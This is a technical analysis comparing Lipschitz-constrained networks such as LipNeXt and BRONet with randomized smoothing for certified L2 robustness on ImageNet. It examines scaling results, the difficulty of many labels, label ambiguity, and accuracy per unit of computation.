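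LipNeXt's lead at this radius depends on which BRONet it is compared with. Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt improves on prior work by 3%, which fits a comparison with the BRONet trained only on real images. The BRONet trained with generated images is 0.5 points behind the larger LipNeXt, or about 250 of the 50,000 validation images, and slightly ahead of the smaller LipNeXt, which has twelve times as many parameters as that BRONet.

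LipNeXt might also gain from generated images. If they raised its certified accuracy as much as they raised BRONet's, the larger network would reach about 44%, but Hu and colleagues did not try this on ImageNet.

### Lipschitz networks and smoothing at radius 1

Smoothing papers usually report ImageNet results from radius 0.5 upward, so Hu and colleagues also trained LipNeXt for radius 1. For each target radius, they set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the target. The larger network's clean accuracy is 57.0% when trained for radius 36/255 but 41.0% when trained for radius 1, so no single LipNeXt is known to achieve both 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255 and 22.4% at 1.

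LipNeXt's result tables contain no smoothing methods. An appendix criticises smoothing for its chance of error and the computation it needs, but gives no accuracies for it. The next table compares the two families. "At least" marks a lower bound taken from a score at a larger radius.

| Method | 36/255 | Radius 1 | Clean accuracy of the radius-1 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 35.0% | 14.2% | 18.8% |
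| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters (2026) | 41.2% | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 (2019) | at least 59% | 37% | 57% |
| Smoothed ensemble without extra data (2022) | at least 57.0% | 44.6% | 57.0% |
| Diffusion-denoised smoothing (2022) | at least 71.1% | 54.3% | 77.1% |

The 59% comes from the conference abstract of Cohen and colleagues, who certified it at radius 57/255, larger than 36/255. Their 37% at radius 1 was measured on 500 images, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. It exceeds LipNeXt's score by 14.6 points, nearly seven standard errors, so the choice of test images cannot explain the lead.

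Smoothing can certify about as many images at radius 3 as LipNeXt does at radius 1. Diffusion-denoised smoothing certifies 29.5% of images at radius 2, and Carlini and colleagues list 23.4% at radius 3 for DRT, the method for training ensembles.

Extra training data explains only part of this lead. Carlini and colleagues used a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, which was trained on images from outside ImageNet and had a clean accuracy of 88.6%. But the ensemble by Horváth and colleagues in the table used no extra data and still certifies twice as many images as LipNeXt at radius 1.

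A tighter certificate would not let the same LipNeXt network match smoothing either. A network's certified accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unaltered images. For the radius-1 network that limit is 41.0%, and diffusion-denoised smoothing and the ensemble already certify more. At 36/255 the limit is 57.0%, at least 14 points below diffusion-denoised smoothing. The Lipschitz networks therefore need higher clean accuracy to match smoothing.

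### Smoothing after 2022

Later smoothing methods certify more images at larger radii, which makes them harder to match. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) remove the noise with a diffusion model and then smooth again locally around the cleaned image. They combine this with classifiers trained for smoothing and certify 53.0% of ImageNet images at radius 1.5, more than twice LipNeXt's score at radius 1. They give the previous best as 36.0%, but Carlini and colleagues had listed 39.8% for DRT at that radius, so the improvement is closer to 13 points than 17.

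*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) guides the denoising over several steps. It improves clean accuracy by two points over the method of Carlini and colleagues, and certified accuracy at larger radii by less. The test used only 250 images, so two points correspond to five images. With a majority vote over five denoised versions of each noisy copy, certified accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of the older method. With 250 images, the standard error at a score of 54% is about 3 points, too large to confirm a slight improvement.

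Any valid smoothing score above 54.3% at radius 1 would widen the gap, and a lower one would leave the 2022 result standing.

### What more parameters add

Hu and colleagues present LipNeXt as evidence that Lipschitz networks can benefit from scale. To save computation, they ran most of their scaling experiments on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet labels, at radius 1. In one series they widened a 32-layer network, and in the other they added layers to a network with 2,048 channels. The two networks in each row of the table have about the same number of parameters.

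| Parameters | Certified accuracy, wider network | Certified accuracy, deeper network |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22.9% (1,024 channels) | 22.4% (8 layers) |
| 128 million | 24.5% (1,456 channels) | 24.7% (16 layers) |
| 256 million | 26.2% (2,048 channels) | 26.2% (32 layers) |
| 512 million | 28.2% (2,896 channels) | 26.9% (64 layers) |
| 1 billion | 30.0% (4,096 channels) | 26.8% (128 layers) |

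Each doubling by width adds 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. The gains from depth shrink at every step, and going from 64 to 128 layers adds nothing.

The last result for depth is doubtful, however. In a third series, Hu and colleagues kept the size at one billion parameters and varied the shape. That series includes the same design of 128 layers and 2,048 channels, but the paper gives its certified accuracy as 28.9% instead of 26.8%, without explaining the difference. If the higher figure is correct, going from 64 to 128 layers adds 2.0 points, so depth still helps. Shape matters little at this size, since the five designs in the series range from 28.6% to 30.0%, with 32 layers the best.

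Only two sizes of LipNeXt can be compared on the full set of 1,000 labels. Doubling the model from one to two billion parameters raised clean accuracy from 40.2% to 41.0%, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 0.9 points, and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 21.1% to 22.4%. The 1.3-point gain at radius 1 is smaller than the gains on 400 labels, but it is similar relative to the score, at about 6%.

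If every further doubling also added 1.3 points, LipNeXt would need about 11 more doublings, to roughly 5 trillion parameters, to match the smoothed ResNet-50's 37%. Reaching 54.3% would take between 24 and 25 doublings. If each doubling instead raised the score by 6% of its current value, LipNeXt would match the ResNet-50 at about 700 billion parameters.

These projections are very weak evidence because they extrapolate many steps from a single measured one. If the two scores have independent errors, sampling error alone means the true gain could be between about 0.8 and 1.8 points. Reaching 37% would then take between about half a trillion and several hundred trillion parameters.

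The projections also assume that the training data and design stay the same. On CIFAR-10, a larger LipNeXt did worse at radius 108/255 until Hu and colleagues added generated images, so size alone may stop helping on ImageNet too. More data could equally increase the gain from each doubling of model size. Hu and colleagues leave training on large image-text datasets for future work. Still, the figures suggest that enlarging the current design on the same data is an impractical way to catch up.

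### Why a thousand labels are hard

The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 30.0% of images at radius 1 with 400 classes, but only 21.1% with all 1,000. Hu and colleagues studied this effect in 2023 by putting the ImageNet classes in random order and training a separate LiResNet for radius 1 on the first 100, the first 200, and so on up to 1,000. From 100 to 1,000 classes, clean and certified accuracy both fell by about 30 points. An ordinary LiResNet trained only for accuracy lost about 10 points.

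One reason is that the certified radius is the smallest of the radii against all the rival labels, so adding a rival to a fixed network can shrink the radius but never enlarge it. Hu and colleagues suggest that training also becomes harder with more labels, because a robust network has to keep regions with different labels 2ε apart while pushing all the boundaries away from the images.

LipNeXt's scores on four datasets show the same pattern. The table includes only networks trained without generated images. At the radius used for each dataset, a perturbation spread evenly over the image changes each colour value by about 0.65 of a grey level.

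| Dataset | Labels | L2 radius | LipNeXt parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 36/255 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 36/255 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 72/255 | 256 million | 45.5% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These datasets differ in more than the number of labels. For example, CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per label as CIFAR-10, and the images are different. The experiment with subsets of ImageNet is better evidence because it keeps the source of the images and the number per label roughly the same.

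Larger images should make a fixed radius easier for a Lipschitz network to certify, by the same averaging argument that applies to smoothing. Averaging each 7×7 block of a 224×224 image gives a 32×32 image and shrinks every change to at most a seventh of its length. A 1-Lipschitz network for 32×32 images can therefore take the averaged image as input, multiply its scores by 7 and certify radii seven times as large.

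Smoothing seems to benefit from ImageNet's larger images despite the extra labels. At radius 1, Cohen and colleagues certified 22% of CIFAR-10 images and 37% of ImageNet images, and diffusion-denoised smoothing certified 35.5% and 54.3%. The best Lipschitz scores at this radius fall from 35.1% on CIFAR-10 to 22.4% on ImageNet. Having a thousand labels therefore does not in itself prevent certification, but current Lipschitz training handles them poorly.

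### Ambiguous and wrong labels

Some ImageNet images are mislabeled, and many show several objects although only one label counts as correct. Suppose a photograph of a desk with a computer screen on it is labeled "desk". Predicting "screen" is reasonable but counts as an error. A prediction of "desk" needs a wide margin over "screen" to be certified, even though the photograph plainly shows both objects.

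Hu and colleagues expect such labels to limit how much a network can learn. They suggest other goals for these images, such as certifying that the correct label stays among the top few predictions or certifying a label for each part of the image.

Label ambiguity cannot explain much of the gap between the two families, because both use the same labels. The ordinary classifier that Carlini and colleagues used matches 88.6% of the validation labels, while the larger LipNeXt matches 57.0% at best. Conflicting labels might still do more harm in Lipschitz training, where a network has limited margins and must use some of them on images with no clear label. Hu and colleagues did not test this separately.

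### What the claims about scale compare

Several papers make claims about scale that a reader could mistake for a claim to have matched smoothing. They compare quite different things.

| Claim | What it compares |
|---|---|
| LiResNet brings deterministic certificates to ImageNet (2023) | deterministic methods only |
| LiResNet certifies 50,000 images in under a minute (2023) | speed, without equal accuracy |
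| The *Recipe* network outperforms several smoothing methods (2024) | accuracy, on CIFAR-10 only |
| BRONet has the best results on ImageNet (2025) | Lipschitz networks only |
| LipNeXt gains up to 8 points at radius 1 (2026) | Lipschitz networks only |
| Lipschitz segmentation is about 600 times faster than smoothing (2025) | accuracy and computing time, on street scenes |

None of these is a claim to have matched smoothing's accuracy on ImageNet. In 2023, Hu and colleagues acknowledged that smoothing had higher reported scores there. In the *Recipe* paper, Hu and colleagues describe a "noticeable performance gap" between the two families, but write that their work bridges it, based on the comparison on CIFAR-10.

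The abstract on Hu and colleagues' conference page for LipNeXt reports an 8-point gain over earlier Lipschitz models. The comparison is with the 2023 LiResNet, which had a certified accuracy of 14.2% at radius 1. LipNeXt has more than twenty times as many parameters, so the gain can't be attributed to design alone.

### Accuracy for a given amount of computation

Lipschitz networks compare best with smoothing when compute is limited. With noise of σ = 1 and α = 0.001, smoothing needs unanimous votes from at least 40 noisy copies of an input to certify radius 1, and at σ = 0.5 it needs at least 301. A Lipschitz network needs a single pass.

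But a pass through LipNeXt takes a lot of computation. Each of the 32 blocks in the larger network multiplies the values at every position by two 5,792×5,792 matrices. If LipNeXt uses the same 16×16 grid of positions as LiResNet, one pass takes about 550 billion multiplications. A ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion, so smoothing could use it to classify roughly 130 noisy copies of an image with the same amount of computation.

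With 130 copies and σ = 1, smoothing can certify radius 1 if at least 122 votes agree. Cohen and colleagues certified 19% of their images at radius 2 with this noise level, which requires a vote share of 97.7%. An image with that share would almost always get 122 of 130 votes, so the smoothed ResNet-50 should certify at least about 19% at radius 1 with the same amount of computation. It would probably certify somewhat more, because images with slightly smaller majorities would often pass too. LipNeXt's 22.4% is within two standard errors of 19%.

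This is a rough estimate of arithmetic, and running time may differ because graphics processors handle LipNeXt's large matrix products efficiently. The estimate also omits the few extra noisy copies of the input that smoothing needs to choose the candidate label. It still shows that counting forward passes exaggerates the advantage of a very large Lipschitz network.

The smoothing methods with the highest scores take far more computation. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, and report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image for the denoiser and classifier together, in batches of 32. On one A100, a certificate takes about 8 minutes if 1.5 seconds is the time for a whole batch, or more than four hours if it is the time for each copy.
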